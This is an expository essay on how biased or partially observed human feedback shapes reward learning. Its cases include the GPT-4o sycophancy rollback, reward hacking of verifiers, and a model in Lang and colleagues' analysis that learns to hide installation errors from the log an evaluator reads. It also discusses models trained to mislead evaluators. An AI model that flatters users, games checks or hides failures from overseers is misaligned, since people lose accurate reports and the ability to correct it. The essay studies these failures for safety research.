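Researchers disagree about how much harm such biases do. Some point out that neural networks can learn from very bad labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled images of handwritten digits for every correctly labelled one, and their network still classified more than 90% of test images correctly. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that with enough data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy as long as fewer than half of the labels in a two-way choice are randomly wrong. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a 2024 dialogue by Zack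 M. Davis, one character asks why, given such results, biased human ratings would cause more than a small loss of performance.

The character's summary of the evidence includes the condition that the correct label must remain more common than any single wrong one. If 100 random labels are spread over ten digits, each digit gets about 10. The one reliable label brings the correct digit to about 11, so it is still the most common.

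A shared bias can violate this condition. Suppose one email confidently states the wrong notice period for cancelling, and another hesitantly states the right one. If 80% of evaluators choose the confident email, a majority of five will choose it 94% of the time. The earlier calculation also gave 94%, but here the extra labels make the majority more likely to choose the wrong answer.

Experiments on verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer, allow a more direct comparison because researchers can control the program's errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which the rewards for 40% of maths questions were reversed. The model Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a standard test, compared with 76% without errors, but a Llama model collapsed at 30%. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also found that tolerance of errors varies sharply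 between models and subjects. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), however, found measurable losses with 20–30% of the annotations wrong. Random errors can therefore do harm even at rates below one half.

Predictable errors can harm training differently from random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), moderate random noise slowed training but barely changed final performance. When the checker wrongly accepted answers that were only approximately correct, the model learned to exploit this. By about step 50, nearly every answer earned a reward, and training stalled. Another pattern of false acceptances, linked to the word "python", drove true performance almost to zero. When the checker rejected correct answers because of their format, the model learned to avoid that format, so training was only delayed.

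Systematic errors in labels can be harmless. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that shifting every rating in the same direction barely affected reward models, just as adding the same amount $c(x)$ to the score of every answer to a prompt $x$ leaves their ranking unchanged. The harmful errors are those that favour a feature a system can produce more of, such as a confident tone.

Training makes these errors more frequent than they were in the labels. Suppose 1% of a system's answers contain a confident falsehood that the reward model scores above everything else. If the system generates 64 independent answers to each question and returns the highest-scoring one, users will receive such a falsehood $1-0.99^{64}$, or 47%, of the time.

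John Wentworth gives a similar reply in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a 2023 dialogue with Eli Tyre. They discuss the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", and that a powerful system maximising their ratings would kill them. Tyre asks why a slightly inaccurate reward model would do more than lose some value where it is wrong. Wentworth answers that an approximation is fine if it is roughly right everywhere, but that human ratings are far from what people want in many situations. Where the two differ, a system gets more reward by pursuing the ratings. Tyre replies that training would also penalise obviously harmful behaviour, and that systems might learn simpler habits, such as not hurting people, before they could model their raters in detail. By the end he accepts Wentworth's reasoning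 as a good guess, but expects advanced AI to surprise everyone.

The experiments support Wentworth's narrower point that networks learn shared errors instead of averaging them out. They do not show that the result would be catastrophic, which depends on how much the ratings differ from what people want and on how capable the system is.

### What better labels would leave

Better labelling would correct many rankings. Repeated labels reduce random error, more time and access to references would help evaluators catch false claims that are stated confidently, and a clear definition of "helpful" would lead evaluators to interpret the word more consistently. These improvements matter even when the task is badly specified, because the email our customer receives should still name the right plan.

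But the labels for her emails had none of these faults. Every evaluator correctly applied a criterion that was itself mistaken, so no measure of consistency or agreement can detect the mistake.

Quality control can even remove evidence of such a mistake. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) argues that an evaluator whose labels are far from the average may know more about the case than the others, and cites a study in which practitioners could not distinguish minority opinions from noise. Suppose the developers add a cancellation notice to the candidates, and one evaluator in twenty has worked in billing and knows how often people renew software they have stopped using. She chooses the notice, and the other nineteen choose email A. In the raw data, 5% of labels favour cancelling, which might lead someone to ask why. If the developers take the majority of five labels for each comparison,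 that figure falls to about 0.1%, and the data set looks cleaner.

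## Learning from outcomes that do not show the error

A developer who finds no fault in the labels could instead check whether the task was set correctly by looking at results, such as whether customers use the emails and seem satisfied. Results expose a mistake only if they would have looked different without it.

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells a story from the medical author Lewis Thomas about a physician at a New York hospital in the early twentieth century. The physician was known for recognising typhoid fever in its early stages. He thought the tongue was the best guide, so he felt patients' tongues before predicting who had the disease, and he was always right. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) adds that he did not wash his hands, so he was infecting the patients himself.

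Each new case gave him another reason to trust his method, and a larger ward would have given him a longer run of successes. To discover his mistake, he needed to know what happened to similar patients whose tongues he had not touched.

### Where a judgement is learned and where it is used

The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story in 2001 to introduce the term "wicked learning environment", in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind learning environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it connects each judgement to its result.

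Hogarth and colleagues make the distinction more precise by separating the learning setting, where a person picks up a rule from experience, from the target setting, where she uses it to predict or choose. The environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches apart from random error, and wicked if it differs systematically. Their running example is a personnel manager who learns from past applicants what test scores mean, then uses the scores to choose among new applicants.

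| Relation between the settings | Example in hiring | Type |
|---|---|---|
| They match exactly | The test predicts performance perfectly | Kind |
| They match except for random error | The test predicts performance imperfectly | Kind |
| Some target cases are missing from the learning setting | Low scorers never got the job, so nobody saw how they would have performed | Wicked |
| Some learning cases no longer occur | High scorers have stopped applying, and the manager does not know it | Wicked |
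| The settings overlap only partly | Past recruits had excellent mentors, who raised their performance | Wicked |
| The settings have nothing in common | The manager judges by physical appearance, which is unrelated to performance | Wicked |

If the test is very noisy, the manager may predict worse in a kind environment than in some wicked ones. Seeing more applicants reduces the random error, but Hogarth and colleagues warn that larger samples may not help with a systematic mismatch. Any error in a kind environment is the manager's own, because she had the information she needed, whereas in a wicked one she can reason perfectly from her experience and still be wrong.

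People usually assume that the two settings match, which saves effort and often gives a good enough answer. Even a manager who knows that some cases are missing has no obvious way to correct for them, because the correction depends on what those cases would have shown.

### A good record from a useless selector

Hogarth and colleagues trace the problem of missing cases to a 1978 paper by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth. Suppose a college receives 100 applications and admits 30 students, 24 of whom succeed. The admissions officer has an 80% success rate and may reasonably feel that she is good at her job.

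Whether the officer is good at selecting applicants depends on the 70 people she rejected. If 14 of them would have succeeded, she picked a group with an 80% success rate and turned away a group with a 20% success rate, which is impressive. But if 56 of the 70 would have succeeded, the rejected group's rate is also 80%, and she could have done as well by choosing at random. *Tests, Decisions and Outcomes* gives the general rule that when a selection method has no validity, the share of applicants who are both selected and successful is the share who would succeed multiplied by the share selected. Here that is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, or 24 applicants in 100. If 63 of the rejected applicants would have succeeded, the officer did worse than chance, even though she still has the same 24 successes.

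More years of admissions would not show whether the officer chooses well. With 3,000 students admitted and 2,400 successes, the margin of error on her 80% success rate would fall from about 14 percentage points to 1.4, but the college would know no more about the people it turned away. It would learn more by admitting ten rejected applicants at random than by admitting thousands of students in the usual way. If the officer's choices are useless, about eight of the ten should succeed, and if they are as good as she thinks, about two should. Eight successes would be roughly 4,000 times as likely in the first case as in the second.

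Even then, the college would have to treat the ten like everyone else. If the original 30 had received extra tutoring, some of their success might be due to the tutoring rather than the officer's ability to spot talent. The physician's case was an extreme version of this, since his own actions caused all the outcomes that seemed to prove him right.

### What evaluators and developers find out

Daniel Kahneman, who documented errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied experts with good intuitions, agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuitive judgement. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs that correlate with what the person is judging, and the person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn them.

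Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, and how the infants fared later showed whether they were right. Stock-pickers fail the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein also cite a review that lists college admissions officers and personnel selectors among the professions in which experienced people perform poorly.

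The evaluator who picked email A is in a similar position. She moves on to the next pair and never hears whether the customer sent the email or who paid the next bill. Any feedback she does get is likely to concern how closely she followed the instructions or how often she agreed with colleagues, and her label for email A would do well on both counts. She has had no opportunity to learn which requests rest on a mistake. In this case she had no valid cue either, since nothing on her screen distinguished the customer from one who wanted another year. (Lang and colleagues have modelled this limited view formally.)

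She may still be a good judge of other things. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals who are skilled at some parts of their work and not others. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at detecting fraud. An evaluator who reads emails all day can probably tell when one is rude or gets the plan's name wrong, because she can check both against the request in front of her. Her skill at those judgements is not evidence that she can tell whether a renewal was the right thing to send.

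An evaluator's confidence is also not a reliable sign that her judgment is correct. Kahneman and Klein report that people's confidence often depends on whether their information is consistent, whatever its quality. A well-written renewal is consistent with a request to renew, so she may feel confident whether or not her judgment is right. Statistics about outcomes may not reduce this confidence. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, feedback from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he remained just as convinced that he understood each new candidate. Partly for this reason, some researchers show evaluators the simulated consequences of an output before they judge it.

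Retraining or replacing the evaluator would therefore achieve little. Brooker (2019), in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, makes the same point about operators of complex machinery. Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the test that led to the Chernobyl disaster, asked how the operators could have compensated for design errors that nobody had told them about. Brooker concludes that a system's designers are responsible for making it as kind as possible to its operators. In reward learning, the designers are the developers, but they too may be learning in a wicked environment.

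Developers see customers' responses only to the outputs the system produces. The outputs that training taught it to avoid are like the 70 rejected applicants, because no one sees how customers would have responded to them. If evaluators never favoured a reply that questioned the request, the assistant will rarely write one, and the developers will collect no evidence that such replies help. Hogarth and colleagues describe a related pattern, the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid whatever went badly once and so never learn that it might go better the next time. For example, if an early assistant asked clumsy questions, its developers could decide that it should not ask any.

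The assistant can also produce misleading evidence, as the physician did. When our customer sends the renewal email, the supplier renews her subscription, and her account shows that she asked to renew and did. A developer who checks the account records will see what looks like strong evidence that customers who request renewal emails want to renew.

User approval is the easiest outcome for developers to collect, and it usually arrives before the consequences do. Suppose 1,000 customers ask for a renewal email, and 100 of them have stopped using the software without thinking about the subscription. One version of the assistant writes the email at once, and 90% of both groups click "thumbs up", for a total of 900. Another version first asks whether the customer still uses the product. This irritates some of the 900 people who do, and their approval falls to 85%, or 765 people. Approval among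 the other 100 rises to 95%, which brings the total to 860.

A trial comparing the two versions would show that customers prefer the one that asks nothing, with 90% approving of it against 86% for the other. If each unwanted renewal costs $200, that version also costs 100 customers $20,000 in total. The approval figures are accurate, and a trial with a million customers would confirm them. To discover the loss, the developers would have to look at something else, such as how many of the renewed accounts anyone uses.

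### The health-care algorithm that predicted cost

One well-documented case comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so many organisations use commercial algorithms to decide who should get them. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from a large academic hospital.

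The algorithm learned from insurance records rather than people's preferences, but its developers had made the same kind of choice of label. The programme was for patients with the greatest health needs. Need is hard to measure, so the developers trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical costs in the coming year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who could consider enrolling them.

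Predicting costs was a reasonable choice, because sicker people generally cost more to treat and the programme was partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten leading algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted costs. The algorithm did well by that measure, and it did not use race as an input. Among patients with a median score, average costs the next year were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, they were $35,541 and $34,059. Checking the predictions against actual costs would therefore have revealed almost no sign of bias.

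Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile, where automatic identification began, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

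Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients had $1,801 less in health care costs per year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Because less money was spent on them at each level of illness, Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to reach the same predicted cost. An algorithm that predicted costs more accurately would reproduce this difference more closely.

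The researchers estimated the effect with a simulation. Whenever a White patient above the threshold was healthier than a Black patient below it, they swapped the two, repeating this until patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those the hospital automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data, changing only the label. For each algorithm, the table gives the share of all costs and of all active chronic conditions that belonged to the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

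| Label used in training | Share of total costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three algorithms was the best at finding patients who scored highly on its own label. A developer would therefore keep the cost algorithm if they judged it by costs, or the health algorithm if they judged it by chronic conditions, so they could not decide which label to use by measuring each algorithm's accuracy on its own label.

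More cost records would not have revealed the fault. When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own national data set of nearly 3.7 million patients, about 75 times the size of the original sample, and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer evidently had the data it needed to find the problem. Diagnosis codes were among the algorithm's inputs, but its developers had used them to predict costs, not to check whether cost was the right thing to predict.

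Changing the label reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The researchers and the manufacturer kept the rest of the system the same and trained it on an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost.

The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need. Patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, and the sickest patients are not always the ones a programme can help most. But the case against using cost to measure need did not depend on having a perfect measure. Diagnoses and blood tests have different weaknesses, and both showed that patients with equal scores were not equally ill.

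The doctors who made many of the enrolment decisions had access to information about individual patients, but they corrected the scores only slightly, if at all. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised it to 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so the doctors were not responsible for the whole shortfall. Still, their decisions gave the manufacturer little reason to suspect the label.

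### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the second case, the developers were measuring people's approval directly. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

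The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

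Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of questions. The results generally looked good, including on the evaluations that tested behaviour. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users received the new model while others kept the old one. It compared users' ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they used the product. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

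Some of the expert testers who talk to each new OpenAI model before release warned that the updated GPT-4o's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release evaluations measured it. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

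Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, considered this the biggest mistake in the episode. The favourable numbers were weaker evidence than they looked. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and testers feel uneasy about faulty updates three times as often as about sound ones. Their unease then raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 25%. If the fault is flattery, users will probably like the faulty update at least as much as a sound one, so their approval is no reason to lower the 25%, however many of them took part.

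The decision was difficult because, on the same figures, three out of four updates that made the testers uneasy would be fine, so a company that held back every one would often delay a good product. The newsletter Interconnects points out that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals to check before a release, and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with a model that just seems strange.

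OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, 25 April, and spent the next two days monitoring it. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The error was to treat a user's immediate approval of an answer as a sign that the answer had served her well. OpenAI already had a better standard in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy. The testers knew this document well and judged the model partly by its principles, whereas the A/B tests measured what users liked. In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered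 how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone who enjoys hearing that her plan to quit her job is brilliant may rate the answer very differently a month later.

More ratings of the same kind probably would not have exposed the problem before release. A larger A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely, but the model had learned to obtain that approval. OpenAI says that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail, which is a different problem from having too few users.

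The evidence is less clear-cut than in the health-care case, though, because OpenAI was monitoring user feedback, among other things, over the weekend when it recognised the fault. The company does not say how much of that feedback was ratings and how much was written complaints. A thumbs-down shows only that a user disliked an answer, but a user who writes that the model praised an obviously bad idea has described the fault. The full release also reached far more people than the test, so it exposed the model to many situations that a small trial would have missed. OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week at the time.

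OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process, and it has committed to blocking a release over behavioural problems even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and give direct feedback. They could describe problems that nobody had designed a test for yet. If the company asked them only for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, it would probably find again that people liked the model.

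## Evaluators who see only part of what happened

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using people's judgments of which of two video clips looked better. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it seemed to be holding the ball when it wasn't touching it. Lang and colleagues cite this as an early case of evaluators misreading what they saw. The evaluators were looking for the right behavior, and a second camera at the side would probably have been enough to correct their mistake.

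Partial observability means that the evaluator sees only some of what happened. It becomes more common as AI systems take on longer tasks. Someone who rates an answer based on a web search has usually not read the pages behind it, and someone who rates an agent's work on a server may see only a log. The subscription evaluator was in the same position because she never saw the accountant's message.

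### From a belief to a reward

Lang and colleagues model such an evaluator as follows. Let $s$ be the full trajectory, $G(s)$ its true return and $o$ the part she observes. On seeing $o$, she gives a probability $B(s \mid o)$ to each trajectory that might lie behind it, and values $o$ at the average return under that belief:

$$\bar G(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s)$$

She then chooses between two observations by the Bradley–Terry formula, with $\bar G$ in place of the scores. Her belief can be any probability distribution, well founded or not.

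Ordinary RLHF treats her labels as judgements of the full trajectories. If each trajectory always produces the same observation $o(s)$, then with unlimited labels RLHF learns the following return, up to a constant:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \bar G(o(s))$$

The learned return of a trajectory therefore measures how good the trajectory looks to the evaluator. Suppose a real grasp is worth 10 and a miss is worth 0, and the evaluator believes that a clip resembling a grasp shows a real one 95% of the time. She values every such clip at 9.5, including one in which the hand only hovers in front of the ball.

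$G_{\text{obs}}$ can be higher or lower than $G$. The overestimation error of a trajectory is $E^+ = \max(0, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$, and its underestimation error is $E^- = \max(0, G - G_{\text{obs}})$. The hovering hand has an overestimation error of 9.5, and a real grasp has an underestimation error of 0.5.

### Two ways to look better

A system can raise $G_{\text{obs}}$ while lowering $G$ by making bad work look good, or by spending effort on making good work look as good as it is. Lang and colleagues define both behaviors relative to a reference policy, which here is the policy with the highest average true return. Below, $J$ is a policy's average true return, $J_{\text{obs}}$ is its average apparent return, and $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$ are its average errors.

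- **Deceptive inflation** means that $\bar E^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher than under the reference policy.
- **Overjustification** means that $\bar E^-$ and $J$ are both lower than under the reference policy.

Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who meets her adviser for one hour a week. She could summarise the past week in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning what to do next. If she spends the full hour on the past week, her adviser gets a more accurate picture of her work, but they plan nothing.

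Their theorem states that whenever the policy RLHF selects is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy is not one that RLHF would select, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. On every trajectory, $G_{\text{obs}} = G + E^+ - E^-$, so for every policy

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar E^+ - \bar E^-$$

The selected policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the best policy but a lower $J$, so its $\bar E^+ - \bar E^-$ must be larger. Either its $\bar E^+$ is higher or its $\bar E^-$ is lower, and each of these differences meets the remaining condition of one of the definitions. The result also covers direct preference optimisation.

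"Deceptive" does not imply intent here. Suppose the subscription assistant can read the customer's inbox, including the accountant's message, but the evaluator cannot. The right email is worth 4 to a customer and the wrong one −3, and the evaluator believes that nine in ten people who ask for a renewal want one. The evaluator therefore values a renewal at $0.9 \times 4 - 0.1 \times 3 = 3.3$ for every customer and a cancellation at −2.3, so the assistant will learn to send everyone a renewal, even when the inbox shows that the customer has left. For those customers the evaluator overestimates the result by 6.3. This is deceptive inflation, even though the assistant has hidden nothing and every sentence in the email may be true.

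### Hiding an error message

In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips. The evaluator sees only the log. The agent can run the CUDA installation normally, which logs success or failure, or add a command that discards error messages. With that command, the log still shows a successful installation but not a failed one.

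Working drivers are worth 1 and a working CUDA installation adds 10. A failed installation costs 5, and hiding the failure costs a further $r$, which is 1 in the figures below. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator believes with probability $h$ that the agent hid a failure, and otherwise that it never tried. She values the silent log at

$$(1-h) \times 1 + h \times (1-5-r) = 1 - h(5+r)$$

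A visible failure is worth $1 - 5 = -4$, and the evaluator recognises it as such. Hiding failures therefore looks better whenever $1 - h(5+r) > -4$, or

$$h < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r = 1$, the threshold is 83%, so an evaluator who suspects a hidden failure in four out of five silent logs still teaches the agent to hide its failures. If she dislikes concealment more, so that $r = 5$, the threshold falls to 50%. Lang and colleagues trained policies on simulated labels for a range of values of $h$ and $r$, and the policies switched from hiding to open logging exactly where the formula predicts.

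The table gives average returns for two settings. In the first, the installation succeeds half the time and $h$ is 50%. In the second, it succeeds one time in ten and $h$ is 90%.

| After installing the drivers | True, first setting | Apparent, first setting | True, second setting | Apparent, second setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
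| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first setting, installing openly is best, but hiding errors looks better to the evaluator by 1. The second setting shows overjustification. The agent should stop once the drivers work, but stopping leaves a silent log, which a suspicious evaluator takes as a probable cover-up. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that fails nine times in ten, just to show that it is hiding nothing.

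A different level of suspicion would not solve the second problem. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one third, stopping is best, but it always looks worse than trying with errors hidden. This is because trying with errors hidden produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success.

These failures occur only when the evaluator doesn't know how the agent behaves. If she knew that it always tried to install CUDA and always hid errors, she would read every silent log as a failure, and hiding errors would no longer help the agent. Lang and colleagues show that an evaluator who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would give correct feedback on average, even if she saw nothing. But a policy changes throughout training, and evaluators learn about the changes mainly from the same incomplete logs.

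### What remains when the learner knows the evaluator's belief

Part of the fault lies with the learner, which assumes that the evaluator saw everything. Suppose the developers correct this and tell the learner precisely what she believes on seeing each log. Under full observation, ideal comparisons determine every return up to one constant. Under partial observation, Lang and colleagues prove that a return function $\tilde G$ fits unlimited labels exactly when

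$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \boldsymbol{\Gamma}$$

Here $c$ is the usual constant. The matrix $\mathbf{B}$ turns a return function into the evaluator's average values, so its kernel, $\ker \mathbf{B}$, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero for each thing she might see. The matrix $\boldsymbol{\Gamma}$ adds up the rewards of the situations in a trajectory, so $\operatorname{im} \boldsymbol{\Gamma}$ contains the returns that some reward could produce. The ambiguity is the intersection of these two sets, which contains the changes to the objective that could not be detected with any amount of this feedback.

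The CUDA example has such an ambiguity because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent used the command that discards errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, her labels stay the same when 100 is added to the value of success with the command and subtracted from the value of success without it. A system trained on the altered objective would always use the command.

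The ambiguity vanishes in a similar example, where the agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a Python library. The normal NumPy command logs only errors, so success and not trying leave the same log, and the labels on that log give only an average of the two. The other logs supply what is missing:

1. Trying to install NumPy without Python, compared with doing nothing, shows how much a failure costs.
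2. Adding that cost back to the value of "install Python, then fail to install NumPy" gives the value of "install Python, then stop".
3. If the evaluator reads a silent log as a success 90% of the time and values it at 4.5 more than stopping, a silent success must be worth $4.5/0.9 = 5$ more than stopping.

A learner can therefore identify the values of two trajectories that look identical to the evaluator if their parts also occur where she can tell them apart. The subscription labels include no such cases. A renewal worth 4 to customers who are staying and −3 to those who have left looks the same to her as one worth 3.3 to everybody, so even a learner that knew her belief exactly could not tell which objective was right.

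Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a version that takes the evaluator's belief into account. They simulated the evaluator and gave the learner her exact choice probabilities. In the NumPy example, the agent can also request a detailed log, which the evaluator would rather not read.

| Setting | Ordinary RLHF | Belief-aware RLHF | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, 50% suspicion | Install, hide errors | Install, hide errors | Install, log errors |
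| CUDA, 10% success, 90% suspicion | Install, log errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, silence read as success 90% of the time | Stop | Install with normal log | Install with normal log |
| NumPy, silence read as success 10% of the time | Install with detailed log | Install with normal log | Install with normal log |

The belief-aware version found the best policy in three of the four cases, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. The remaining ambiguity explains the failure in the first row. The second row has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck. In another of their examples, some objectives that fit the labels lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does.

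If there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the learned return. But developers would first need a good estimate of what real evaluators believe, which differs from person to person.

### A disputed experiment with people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training of this kind makes real people worse judges. The evaluators had access to the relevant material but little time to use it. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was correct. They worked from a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words) and the model's argument for its answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned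 more for correct decisions.

The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of arguments on this task, and the other from general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they observed that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

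Correctness barely changed under any of these rewards, but approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points. The last column below covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
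| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% on a two-way decision is worse than chance. The evaluators still made an effort, using their full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on the programs than before. The trained question-answering model backed wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that were harder to read but passed every test the evaluators thought of.

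These results were widely read as evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that reading in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code cut the passages so short that GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the questions as unanswerable. The reward models did not receive the passage at all. Because the model being trained usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model had no passage to check answers against, training could improve little except how convincing the answers sounded. In the programming task, the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

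Chandna and colleagues then reran the question-answering experiment with the general reward. They used a newer model, gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, and let the model reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but in the original setup it had stayed at around 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from seeing the full text.

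The critique reruns only one of the three experiments and does not repeat the human study. It also accepts that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead. Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had restricted the information deliberately, to imitate people who have no time to check long documents. But their paper does not mention this and presents the setup as standard.

The error rates are still good evidence that these models became harder to judge, but poor evidence of how often a well-built RLHF system would mislead people. The dispute also supports the theory of partial observability, though neither side set out to test it. Models rewarded by a grader that could not see the passage learned to persuade. In the one rerun, where both the grader and the model could see the passage, the trained model gave correct answers.

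### Why asking the system may not help

An evaluator could ask the system about events that it observed and she missed. For example, the system may have information about whether an installation failed, even if the log doesn't show it. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a capable system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about facts hidden from the people asking.

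In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use causal diagrams to describe the problem. These diagrams show what influences what and which facts each party can see. They call an answer honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. The evaluator can see neither the hidden fact nor the system's beliefs, so she cannot reward honesty directly. She can only reward answers that match her own best guess.

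Their first theorem concerns evaluators who make learnable mistakes. A mistake is learnable if, given what the system can see, the most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Suppose an agent has evidence that makes it 90% sure an installation failed. It has also learned that an evaluator who sees a silent log says "it did not fail" 80% of the time. The honest answer, "it failed", would match her verdict only 20% of the time, so an agent that maximises its reward will say it did not fail. Friedl and colleagues prove that if such mistakes occur in training, every fully capable system is dishonest and becomes an evaluation simulator, which gives whatever answer it predicts the evaluator will think true.

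Random mistakes do not have this effect. If the evaluator knew the truth but clicked the wrong button 20% of the time, she would click "it failed" with probability $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2$, or 74%, and honesty would still earn the most reward.

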